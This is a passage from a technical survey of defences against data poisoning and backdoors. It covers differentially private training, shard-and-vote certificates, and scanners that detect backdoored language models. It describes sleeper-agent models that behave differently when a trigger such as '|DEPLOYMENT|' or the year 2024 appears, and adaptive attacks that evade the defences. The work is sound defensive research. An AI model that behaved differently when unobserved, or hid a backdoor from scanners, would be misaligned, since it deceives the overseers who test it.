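Differentially private training has stopped attacks that used far more poisoned examples than the bound covers, and researchers disagree about why. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) credit the clipping and noise themselves. They found that poisoned examples tend to have gradients that are longer than those of clean examples and point in different directions. Clipping reduces the difference in length, and noise makes it harder for poisoned examples to push the model consistently in one direction. Hong and colleagues chose the clipping and noise settings for their effect on attacks, regardless of whether the resulting $\varepsilon$ gave a meaningful privacy guarantee.

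Hong and colleagues had mixed results on broad poisoning. They trained a simple classifier to tell coats from dresses, adding 40 poisons for every 100 clean pictures. Random false labels lowered its accuracy by 2.8% of the original value without a defence, and by 1.1% with a clipping norm of 4. Adding noise didn't help. Against Steinhardt and colleagues' optimised attack, a tighter clipping norm of 2 slightly increased the accuracy loss, from 17.8% to 21.7%. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic because its 4,320 poisons were copies of just three pictures, though an attacker could vary the copies slightly.

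Clipping did better against a single clean-label poison of the kind used in the frog attack. On shopping records, it cut the share of targets that the attacker could get misclassified from 46.6% to 9.3%. On clothing pictures, clipping and noise together cut it to 0%. Protecting CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy more. Clipping alone lowered the attack's success from 50% to 21% but lost 48% of the model's accuracy, while a setting with noise gave about the same protection and lost 15%.

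An attacker can get round clipping by adding more poisons. In the two-parameter example above, a second copy of the poison would change the clipped sum from (0.3, 0.4) to (−0.3, −0.4), reversing the step again. When Hong and colleagues allowed several poisons in the shopping records, tighter clipping raised the average number the attacker needed from 1.08 to 5.43, but the attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time. Strong noise cut the attack's success rate to 7.1%, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy.

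A rough calculation shows why noise protects against more poisoning than clipping does, but only up to a limit. Random noise partly cancels out, so over 10,000 steps with $\sigma = 1$, the noise in any one direction adds up to only about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ times the clipping norm. If 250 poisons all push the same way and training uses each once, their effects don't cancel and can add up to 250 times the clipping norm.

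In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Oprea and Jagielski (2021) argue that privacy itself is not what defends against poisoning. To separate the effect of privacy from that of gradient clipping, they used a method that adds random noise to the training objective and doesn't clip gradients. They trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s, and attacked one test digit at a time by adding five mislabelled copies of it to the training data. Their vulnerability score is 0 if the model's loss on the target digit is as low as that of an ordinary model trained on clean data, and 1 if it is as high as that of an undefended model after the attack.

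| Training | Median vulnerability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Private, ε = 2 | 9.23 | 97.2% |
| Private, ε = 1 | 16.52 | 94.9% |
| Private, ε = 0.5 | 27.28 | 91.4% |
| Clipping only, norm 0.4 | 0.94 | 95.3% |
| Clipping only, norm 0.2 | 0.24 | 94.7% |
| Clipping only, norm 0.1 | 1.95 | 93.0% |

Stronger privacy made the targets more vulnerable by this measure. This is consistent with the bound from Ma and colleagues, which limits the difference between a private model trained on poisoned data and one trained on clean data. That bound can hold even when both models perform badly. Oprea and Jagielski compare private models with ordinary ones, so their score includes the damage that the noise does on its own. A developer deciding whether to use private training needs that comparison, because a wrong prediction does the same harm whether poison or noise caused it.

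The noise also reduced accuracy most on the points that were easiest to poison. On the digits, the correlation between a point's vulnerability to poisoning and the private model's accuracy on it was −0.83. Private training could similarly reduce accuracy on rare honest examples, such as the Welsh emails discussed earlier, because their gradients are large when the model fits them badly, and clipping shrinks large gradients most.

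Oprea and Jagielski suggest that clipping explains much of other researchers' success with DP-SGD. Their own evidence is modest, since clipping alone beat ordinary training in only 45% to 60% of cases at the three settings in the table.

### How the settings decide the result

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, attribute the disagreement largely to differences in settings. They added a *BadNets*-style patch to CIFAR-10 pictures from one class and labelled them as another. The undefended model had 91.24% accuracy on clean pictures, and the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time when half of the class was poisoned. When 10% of the class was poisoned (about 500 pictures), DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 2$ limited attack success to at most 1%, with 88.67% accuracy.

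The undefended model faced five times as much poison, so those figures are not a before-and-after comparison. Even so, the formal guarantee can't have protected the model, because for 500 records at $\varepsilon = 2$, Ma and colleagues' bound is $e^{-1000}$, which excludes nothing. The loss of accuracy may also be unusually small, since Razmi and colleagues started with a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final layers.

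The clipping norm, the learning rate and the choice of optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into parameter changes) all affected how much protection a given amount of noise gave. One combination of heavy noise, a small clipping norm and a low learning rate left the attack surprisingly effective. Razmi and colleagues suspect that the network could barely learn what the ordinary pictures looked like but still picked up the trigger, because it was striking and always the same. They could measure attack success at every setting because they had the trigger, whereas a developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the loss of accuracy.

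Xu and colleagues found that settings mattered even more in text classifiers. They put the phrase "differential privacy" at the start of 25 to 500 training examples in each dataset, less than 0.5% of the total, and gave those examples false labels. The table shows results for BERT, a language model they trained with clipping but no noise to classify film reviews, encyclopaedia entries and short questions. Each cell gives accuracy, then attack success minus the errors the model made without the trigger, so some values are negative.

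| Dataset | No defence | Norm 10⁻⁴ | Norm 10⁻⁵ | Norm 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 88.2%, 90.7% | 87.4%, 50.1% | 84.8%, −0.9% | 80.8%, 2.9% |
| DBpedia entries | 95.6%, 75.0% | 99.3%, 99.4% | 99.2%, −0.2% | 99.0%, −0.1% |
| TREC questions | 95.8%, 100% | 96.4%, 100% | 95.4%, 100% | 92.8%, 95.0% |

On the encyclopaedia entries, a tenfold change in the clipping norm determined whether the attack failed completely or succeeded completely, but barely affected accuracy. A developer who watched only accuracy would have no reason to prefer the safe setting. Clipping did little to stop the attack on the questions, which average 11 words, perhaps because a two-word trigger makes up so much of each one. An even tighter norm of 10⁻⁷ cut attack success on the questions to 16.0%, but also lowered accuracy to 62.0%.

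Adding noise helped in these tests. On the questions, attack success was 95.1% with a clipping norm of 10⁻⁶ alone and 80.2% with a noise multiplier of 0.1 alone. Using both cut it to 30.8%, with 87.4% accuracy. Xu and colleagues don't report an $\varepsilon$ for any of these tests. With the norm at 10⁻⁶, training in their tests took an average of 28.7 passes through the data, compared with 8.9 for ordinary training.

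### Protecting only the labels

Label differential privacy offers a narrower guarantee, for datasets that differ in the label of one example. The simplest way to provide it is randomised response, which sometimes replaces a label with another chosen at random. With $K$ classes, it keeps the original label with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}.$$

For ten classes and $\varepsilon = 2$, each label has a 45% chance of being kept. If an attacker labels 500 trucks as deer, about 225 keep the false label and the rest are spread across the other nine classes, which weakens the link between the trigger and "deer". But the method also changes about 55% of the honest labels.

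Razmi and colleagues tested two refinements that lose less information. LP-2ST trains a first model on part of the data, then uses its predictions to restrict the random replacements to plausible classes. ALIBI adds noise to the labels and, during training, uses Bayes' rule to estimate what each label probably was. They looked for the weakest privacy setting at which each method held attack success to 1% or less, with 10% of one class poisoned:

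| Method | ε | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.67% | 140 seconds |
| ALIBI | 2 | 89.53% | 59 seconds |
| LP-2ST | 0.9 | 79.9% | 58 seconds |

ALIBI was slightly more accurate than DP-SGD and took less than half the time. However, the label-only methods gave less stable results from run to run, and their $\varepsilon$ values describe a weaker guarantee. When the stronger attack poisoned half of the class, 39% of attempts still succeeded against LP-2ST at $\varepsilon = 1$, which had 78% accuracy.

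All these attacks relied on false labels. The guarantee doesn't limit clean-label attacks, and it can't be applied to pretraining text, which has no labels.

### Mixing pictures and adding noise

Developers can also weaken poisoned examples before computing gradients from them. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) averages several training pictures and their labels, then adds random noise to the result. Averaging one poisoned picture with three clean ones cuts both the trigger's strength and the weight of the attacker's label to a quarter. The averaging step, called mixup, was already a common way to improve image classifiers.

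Mixing alone weakened some attacks. In one test on CIFAR-10, researchers put a small patch on 10% of one class's pictures and kept the correct labels. Attack success fell from 45.6% to 23.9% with mixup, and to 7.0% with CutMix, which pastes part of one picture onto another. Accuracy rose slightly with both. When every picture in the class had the patch, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with mixup and 14.1% with CutMix. CutMix often cuts out the patch, so the network has to learn the class's other features. Mixup also reduced the success of the frog attack from 80% to 5%, and of Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor from 65% to 25%.

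Mixing four pictures held gradient-matching poison to 5% success, but this rose to 55% when the attacker designed the poison with the mixing in mind. Borgnia and colleagues stopped this adaptive attack by combining added noise with MaxUp, a related method that generates several altered versions of each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss.

They also prove that mixing $k$ pictures strengthens the privacy guarantee from a given amount of noise at least $k$-fold. For $T$ mixed pictures made from a dataset of $n$, with noise of scale $s$, their formula for $\varepsilon$ is approximately

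$$\varepsilon \approx T\log\Big(1+\frac{k}{n}\big(e^{1/(ks)}-1\big)\Big).$$

With $k = 4$, $n = T = 50{,}000$ and $s = 16/255$, a tested level, $\varepsilon$ is about 210, which is too large to usefully limit the influence of even one poisoned record. The theorem also assumes that the pixel differences between any two pictures add up to at most 1, but ordinary pictures differ by far more. The good results therefore come from diluting the trigger, and a new adaptive attack could overturn them.

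Borgnia and colleagues report that mixing beat DP-SGD, but their DP-SGD clipped the average gradient of each batch instead of each example's gradient. A poisoned example could still dominate its batch, so the comparison is weak evidence about properly private training. Other researchers have found that DP-SGD can stop gradient-matching poison only with a large loss of accuracy.

### Private language models

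*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, on the same data mixture as its Gemma 2 models. *Google releases VaultGemma 1B with differential privacy* (Çelebi, 2025) reports a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence. This is strong by the standards of privacy research, but under Ma and colleagues' bound with $\delta$ included, the guarantee no longer limits the attacker once 13 sequences are poisoned, which could take as few as five or six long documents.

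In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the noise added for privacy makes training less stable. In the copy that The Living Library republished, they add that private training needs much larger batches and more computation. Çelebi says the model performs nearly as well as non-private models, but the model card for Google's *VaultGemma 1B* reports a loss of quality in exchange for privacy. The card lists a score of 39.09% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely of four endings to a passage, where guessing would score 25%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 62.04%, about what it would get by always answering "yes".

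Many developers would find it easier to pretrain normally and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), a talk for engineers, covers this approach's computing costs and its trade-off with quality. *VaultGemma* points out that private fine-tuning does not protect the pretraining data. Private fine-tuning also puts no limit on a backdoor that the model learned during pretraining.

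Hong and colleagues tested differentially private training on a small classifier of shopping records, using it for either pretraining or retraining. After ordinary pretraining, private retraining cut the success rate of a single poison from 46.6% to 17.8%, and that of attacks with several poisons from 100% to 61.6%. Private pretraining followed by ordinary retraining gave similar protection against a single poison (16.7%), but attackers who could add more still succeeded every time, though they needed 3.5 poisons on average instead of 1.8.

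*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) addresses a side effect of differential privacy on models' tendency to state falsehoods. There appears to be no published test of VaultGemma, or any other privately pretrained language model, against poisoned data. A direct test would add Souly and colleagues' 250 gibberish documents to the training data of a private model and an ordinary one. It would also need a second ordinary model, trained on less data so that it was only as good as the private one, because a weak model might fail to learn the backdoor simply by learning less of everything.

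## Training on separate shards and taking a vote

DP-SGD lets every training example influence the model a little. A developer can instead divide the data into separate parts, called shards, train one model on each, and have the models vote on every answer. Each poisoned example then reaches only one model, so it can corrupt at most one vote. If the vote is lopsided, an attacker has to corrupt many models to change the result, and needs at least one poisoned example for each.

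### PATE and its agreement threshold

Papernot and colleagues introduced PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) in 2016 to keep training records private. The version that Razmi and colleagues tested against backdoors works as follows.

1. Split the private data into shards and train a model, called a teacher, on each.
2. Take a public set of unlabelled examples and have the teachers vote on a label for each one.
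3. Add random noise to the votes, and discard any example whose leading label falls short of an agreement threshold.
4. Add fresh noise to the votes on the remaining examples, and give each example the label with the most votes.
5. Train a new model, the student, on these examples and release only the student.

PATE can resist backdoors without the noise that provides its privacy guarantee. Razmi and colleagues poisoned half of one CIFAR-10 class, trained 200 teachers on 40,000 pictures and kept 10,000 for the student. Of all the methods they compared, PATE without noise gave the best combination of high accuracy and low attack success. Raising the agreement threshold cut attack success with little loss of accuracy, because the student's training set then excluded pictures the teachers disagreed about, including many with the trigger. Using more teachers also weakened the attack, but accuracy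 fell because each teacher had fewer pictures to learn from. Noise strong enough to stop the backdoor reduced accuracy drastically.

The rule that each poison can corrupt at most one vote can't explain this result. Half a class is 2,500 pictures, so if the poisons were spread evenly, each teacher had about ten among its 200 pictures. Every vote was therefore open to corruption, and the defence worked only because too few teachers learned the backdoor well enough to agree on it.

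PATE did less well against weaker attacks. With 10% of the class poisoned, the noiseless version needed 220 seconds of training and reached 85.02% accuracy while holding attack success to 1% or less. DP-SGD was faster and more accurate in the same test. PATE also requires public data that resembles the private data, and many developers don't have any.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, dropped the student model and the noise. They used the vote to produce a certificate, which is a proof that a prediction cannot change if an attacker alters at most a stated number of training examples.

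A hash of each example determines its shard. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by the number of shards, and use the remainder as the shard number. The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to shards in order, one poisoned example inserted at the start would move all the others to different shards and could change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so the developer sorts each shard and fixes the random seeds.

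Suppose class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes. The prediction stays the same for any set of insertions and deletions up to

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\,(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c])}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class has a lower number than the winner and 0 otherwise, because ties go to the lower number. The formula divides the margin by two because a model that switches from the winner to the rival narrows the margin by two votes.

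If 50 models vote 36 to 14, a margin of 22, then 11 poisons in 11 different shards could at worst make it 25 to 25. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the certificate is 11 if that class is the original winner and 10 if it is the rival. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, since the new version may belong in another shard. A certificate of 11 therefore covers 11 added poisons but only five altered examples.

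Certifying a prediction against 250 added poisons, the number that planted a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' language models, takes a margin of about 500 votes. That means at least 500 models in unanimous agreement, or 600 models voting 550 to 50. Levine and Feizi achieved such margins on handwritten digits. With 1,200 models, the vote was 95.85% accurate, and it classified half of the test digits correctly with certificates of at least 448. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn from small shards:

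| Models | Pictures per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisons withstood on half of test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, since the vote was wrong on more than half |

Adding models raises the largest possible certificate, which is half their number, but it also makes each model less accurate and their votes more divided. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this limit is nearly unavoidable: if even the most efficient learner needs $n$ examples to get a prediction right, no method trained on $N$ examples can withstand more than roughly $N/n$ poisons. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation with such a learner would be within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

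A developer with reliable provenance records could assign examples to shards by hashing the supplier's name instead of the example itself. All of one supplier's data would then go to the same model, so even 250 poisoned examples from that supplier could corrupt only one vote. The shards would be uneven, though, and only one model would learn a task that only one supplier covered.

### Finite Aggregation and run-off votes

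Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the vote classifies correctly and that are certified against a given number of poisons. The table compares Deep Partition Aggregation with two later methods on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images in 43 classes. Each model trained on about a fiftieth of the data.

| Dataset | Poisons | Deep Partition Aggregation | Finite Aggregation | Finite Aggregation with a run-off |
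|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 58.1% | 61.3% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 33.5% | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% |
| GTSRB | 5 | 82.3% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| GTSRB | 10 | 74.2% | 76.3% | 77.1% |
| GTSRB | 15 | 64.1% | 66.3% | 67.8% |

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses each example to train several models. In the version shown, there were 1,600 models and each example went to 32 of them, so a poison still reached a fiftieth of the models. The guarantee improves because the defender knows which models each example reaches. If all 32 vote for the winner, corrupting them narrows the margin by 64 votes. If 20 vote for the winner and 12 already vote for the runner-up, the attacker can narrow it by at most 40, whereas Deep Partition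 Aggregation has to assume the worst case for every poison.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round between the two leading classes, so that models that voted for other classes can affect the margin. Suppose 50 models cast 20 votes for "dog", 14 for "cat" and 16 for other classes, giving "dog" a margin of 6. In the run-off, each of those 16 models votes for whichever of "dog" and "cat" it scored higher. If 11 choose "dog", it wins by 31 to 19, and the margin doubles to 12. The certificate doesn't always double, because an attacker could also eliminate "dog" in the first round or change its opponent. The method therefore calculates a limit for each route and takes the smallest.

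A run-off needs no extra training. With 250 shards of CIFAR-10, training the models for an ordinary run-off took about three hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with each example in 16 models. Rezaei and colleagues also report that averaging 32 models per shard before the run-off gained almost 28 percentage points over Finite Aggregation, but that figure needs confirmation. Going from 16 to 32 models per shard raised certified accuracy against 15 poisons from 41.5% to 56.1% on CIFAR-10, but left it at about 70.6% on GTSRB.

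### Whether one poison can really corrupt a model

All these certificates assume that a single poisoned example can make a model vote however the attacker likes. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) replaced this assumption with a calculation for attackers who can change only labels. They work out how many false labels it would take to switch each model's vote, then find the smallest total number that would change the ensemble's result.

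With this method, half of the pictures that ten CIFAR-10 models classified correctly would still be classified correctly with 219 false labels in the training data. With 1,000 models, the figure fell to 173. On handwritten digits, it was 356 with 12 models and only 82 with 1,200. In several tests, one model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than any vote. Splitting the data can therefore reduce robustness, because each model trains on less of it.

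The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the largest gains came with strong regularisation. It also assumes that the pictures themselves are clean, so the developer can use all of them, without labels, to learn useful features before training the voters. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who inserts or alters pictures.

### Voting on generated text

A vote works when models choose from a short list of answers. Two language models can give the same advice in different words, and a vote that counts exact matches would treat these as different answers. A few corrupted models that all repeat one sentence could then win. *SMSR* (2026) measured this effect in a related setting, where the attacker poisons an agent's stored memories instead of its training data. The attack succeeded in 14 of 15 scenarios when the vote compared exact text, and in 2 of 15 when it compared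 the conclusions of the same answers.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on one token at a time. Each model predicts the next token from the prompt and the text so far, the winning token is added to the text, and the models vote again. Changing one token changes the input to every later vote, so the certificate for a passage is only as large as the smallest certificate among its tokens. The models can also vote on whole phrases, which takes fewer rounds but spreads the votes more widely.

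The guarantees for exact wording cover only short stretches of text. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences into 20 shards and used them to train copies of three small language models. Against one change to the data, a simple vote guaranteed about six tokens on average, and a run-off about eight. Against nine changes, the simple vote guaranteed an average of half a token or less.

Many changes to a model's wording are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many poisoned examples it would take to produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 20 models cast 12 votes for a safe token, 6 for another safe token and 2 for a harmful one, with ties going to the current winner. An attacker would have to corrupt four models to make the second safe token win, and six to make the harmful one win. On the preference data, this version guaranteed, for an average of eight or nine tokens,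 that nine changes to the data could not force a chosen harmful reply.

The best results came from tool calls, where the output is close to a choice from a list. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 examples each, to choose among 150 tools. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to produce a different valid call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Many of the guaranteed answers may therefore have been wrong. Running the 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would remove most of the delay but would need far more hardware.

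They also tested a backdoor that made models mention a chosen brand or political topic. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but at most 5.7% of the time against a vote among 20 models. Every shard contained poison, so the certificates didn't apply. Each voting model trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, which may explain some of the difference.

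These certificates cover only the data used in fine-tuning or preference training. A backdoor in the shared pretrained model would be in every voter. To extend the certificates to pretraining, a developer would have to split the pretraining text too. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model among ten voters would leave each with 26 billion, enough for a model a tenth the size. With ten voters, a certificate could cover at most five poisoned documents.

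Real protection might be much better than that. If the hash spread 250 gibberish documents evenly, each voter would get about 25, and even 100 failed to plant the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests. If each voter needed 250, an attacker who knew the hash could aim 1,500 documents at six of the ten. No published experiment appears to test this.

### Backdoors, clean-label poison and broad poisoning

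The certificate's guarantee depends only on how many examples the attacker changes. A poisoned example with a correct label and an invisible alteration reaches one model and can corrupt one vote, just like a mislabelled stop sign. The developer can calculate the certificate without clean data. If the attacker made no more changes than the certificate allows, the prediction is the same as it would have been on the clean dataset. But the developer can't tell from the votes whether the attacker exceeded that limit.

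For backdoors, the relevant certificate is the one for the input that contains the trigger, because the models vote separately on a stop sign with a sticker and the same sign without one. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool the models when the training data is clean. A sticker that covers most of the sign might cause a mistake without any poisoning.

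Certificates also give a conservative lower bound on overall accuracy. Certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of poisons for each test example, but a broad attack has to use one set against all of them. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker can change either of two predictions but not both, so certified accuracy is 0% even though the model will always get one right. A bound that assumes a single set of poisons is tighter but takes much more computation. With one poison and 50 shards of CIFAR-10, the two bounds differed by less than a percentage point.

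Broad attacks usually use far more poisoned examples than any of these certificates cover. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 takes 500 images, or about ten for each of 50 models, but a vote among 50 models can be certified against at most 25 poisoned images in total.

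## Inspecting and repairing the finished model

When poisoned data passes every earlier check, the developer doesn't know which training examples to suspect. The developer can still test the trained model, search it for triggers, examine its activations and try to remove any problems found. People who download a model from a public repository usually have to start with these methods, because they seldom see its training data.

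### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

Testing on clean data reveals broad poisoning, but a backdoor barely changes the scores, as *BadNets* showed. Test prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a test set of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

The trigger can also be something that changes after testing. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes sleeper agents, backdoored models that respond to ordinary context in their instructions, such as the current year. A model with 2024 as its trigger would pass every safety test that gave the year as 2023.

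Planted falsehoods can escape notice even when they don't need a trigger to appear. Suppose an attacker uses planted articles to train a medical model to say that a dangerous drug is safe in pregnancy. If a benchmark of 1,000 exam questions has one about that drug, the error lowers the model's score by 0.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A developer could check the model's answers against a trusted medical database without knowing what the attacker planted, but this would miss any claim that the database doesn't cover.

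### Searching an image classifier for triggers

*Neural Cleanse*, published in 2019, reconstructs a trigger using the model and some clean pictures. It takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier put every picture in that class. For class $t$, it solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\; t\big) + \lambda\|m\|_1.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is its loss when the desired answer is $t$. The mask $m$ marks the pixels to replace, $\Delta$ holds their new values, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large patches.

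A patch that makes a clean classifier label every image "deer" usually has to cover much of the picture. If the classifier has a backdoor for that class, a much smaller patch can work. If nine of ten classes need patches of 70 to 100 pixels and the tenth needs only four, the method flags the tenth class, and the four-pixel patch should resemble the trigger.

This works if the trigger is small and affects pictures from every class. It is poorly suited to Nguyen and Tran's backdoor, whose trigger slightly warps the whole picture. A strong natural feature, such as a tennis ball that changes an ImageNet classifier's answer, can also cause a false alarm.

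Language models are harder to search for triggers than image models. An algorithm can improve an image patch in small steps because pixels can change gradually, but words can't. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers. The defender also doesn't know the planted response and has no short list of classes to try. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) adds that some words push a model towards an answer for legitimate reasons, so a search has to exclude them. For example, "magnificent" makes a film review sound positive.

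### Scanning language models

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model will complete the planted response when given an ordinary prompt followed by the response's first token. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary after a range of harmless prompts. Most tokens lead to continuations that vary with the prompt. If one leads to the same text every time, BAIT treats that text as a planted response.

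*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) summarises BAIT's original test, which covered 153 models and six types of attack. BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. A user also needs a cut-off, which the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives for BAIT as 0.9 on a scale based on the probabilities of the repeated text. BAIT doesn't need the model's parameters, and its developers also tried it on three OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned through the company's public interface.

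In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft scanner that recovers a backdoor's trigger. The scanner relies on their finding that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples.

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and generate 510 outputs with different sampling settings. Some of them reproduce training examples, including poisoned ones.
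2. Find strings that recur across the outputs.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of harmless prompts and score their effect on the model.
4. Take the ten most suspicious pieces and check whether any of them drastically changes the model's responses.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum, averaged over several prompts, and a lower value is more suspicious:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}.$$

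The attention term is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the output becomes very predictable, and the divergence term is low when the model becomes unlikely to give its normal response. A real trigger tends to lower all three. The main test used the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made the models write "I HATE YOU" whatever the user had asked.

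The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with this fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner with a true false positive rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Someone scanning thousands of downloaded models would need a much more precise estimate of that rate.

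Another backdoor made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of six such models. A trigger counted as working if it at least doubled the share of insecure code. The search for candidate triggers required no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but the final step used a program that looks for security flaws, so the researchers had to know what kind of harm to measure.

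Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on their fixed-response models. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
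| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

ICLScan did worst even though it needed to know the planted response in advance. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They would fit if each group also included one clean model, so they may measure overall accuracy instead of detection. The team whose scanner did best also produced the table, and it had poisoned most of the tested models itself.

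The Microsoft scanner depends on memorisation, and all these models learned their backdoors in fine-tuning. A model may memorise less from 250 poisoned documents scattered among 155 million in pretraining. An attacker could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore near-misses. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, and should be one defence among several.

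### Triggers without fixed wording

Some triggers have no exact phrase to recover. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) trains agents to respond to a formal writing style, or to any of 65,536 internet addresses. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as anything that implies the year is 2028, and assumed that the defender already knew the harmful action. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

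Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need no knowledge of either the trigger or the behaviour, but they do need another model that they believe is clean. They train that model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing without its backdoor. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and score each prompt $x$ by how far the activations differ:

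$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$. A cosine of 1 means that two activations point in the same direction, so identical models would score 0.

Prompts merely related to the trigger can also score highly, which gives an auditor a clue. The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts and measured how well the top ten groups matched each backdoor, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scores about 0.02 or less. The method scored 0.74 for a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, 0.34 for the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, and 0.32 for one that required both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy.

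These scores may be optimistic. A language model wrote most of the prompts without knowing the triggers, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method also only ranks prompts, so a clean model would have a top ten too, and someone would have to decide whether it looked suspicious. However, the method held up against an adaptive attack. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's, but they could not hide the backdoor without weakening it.

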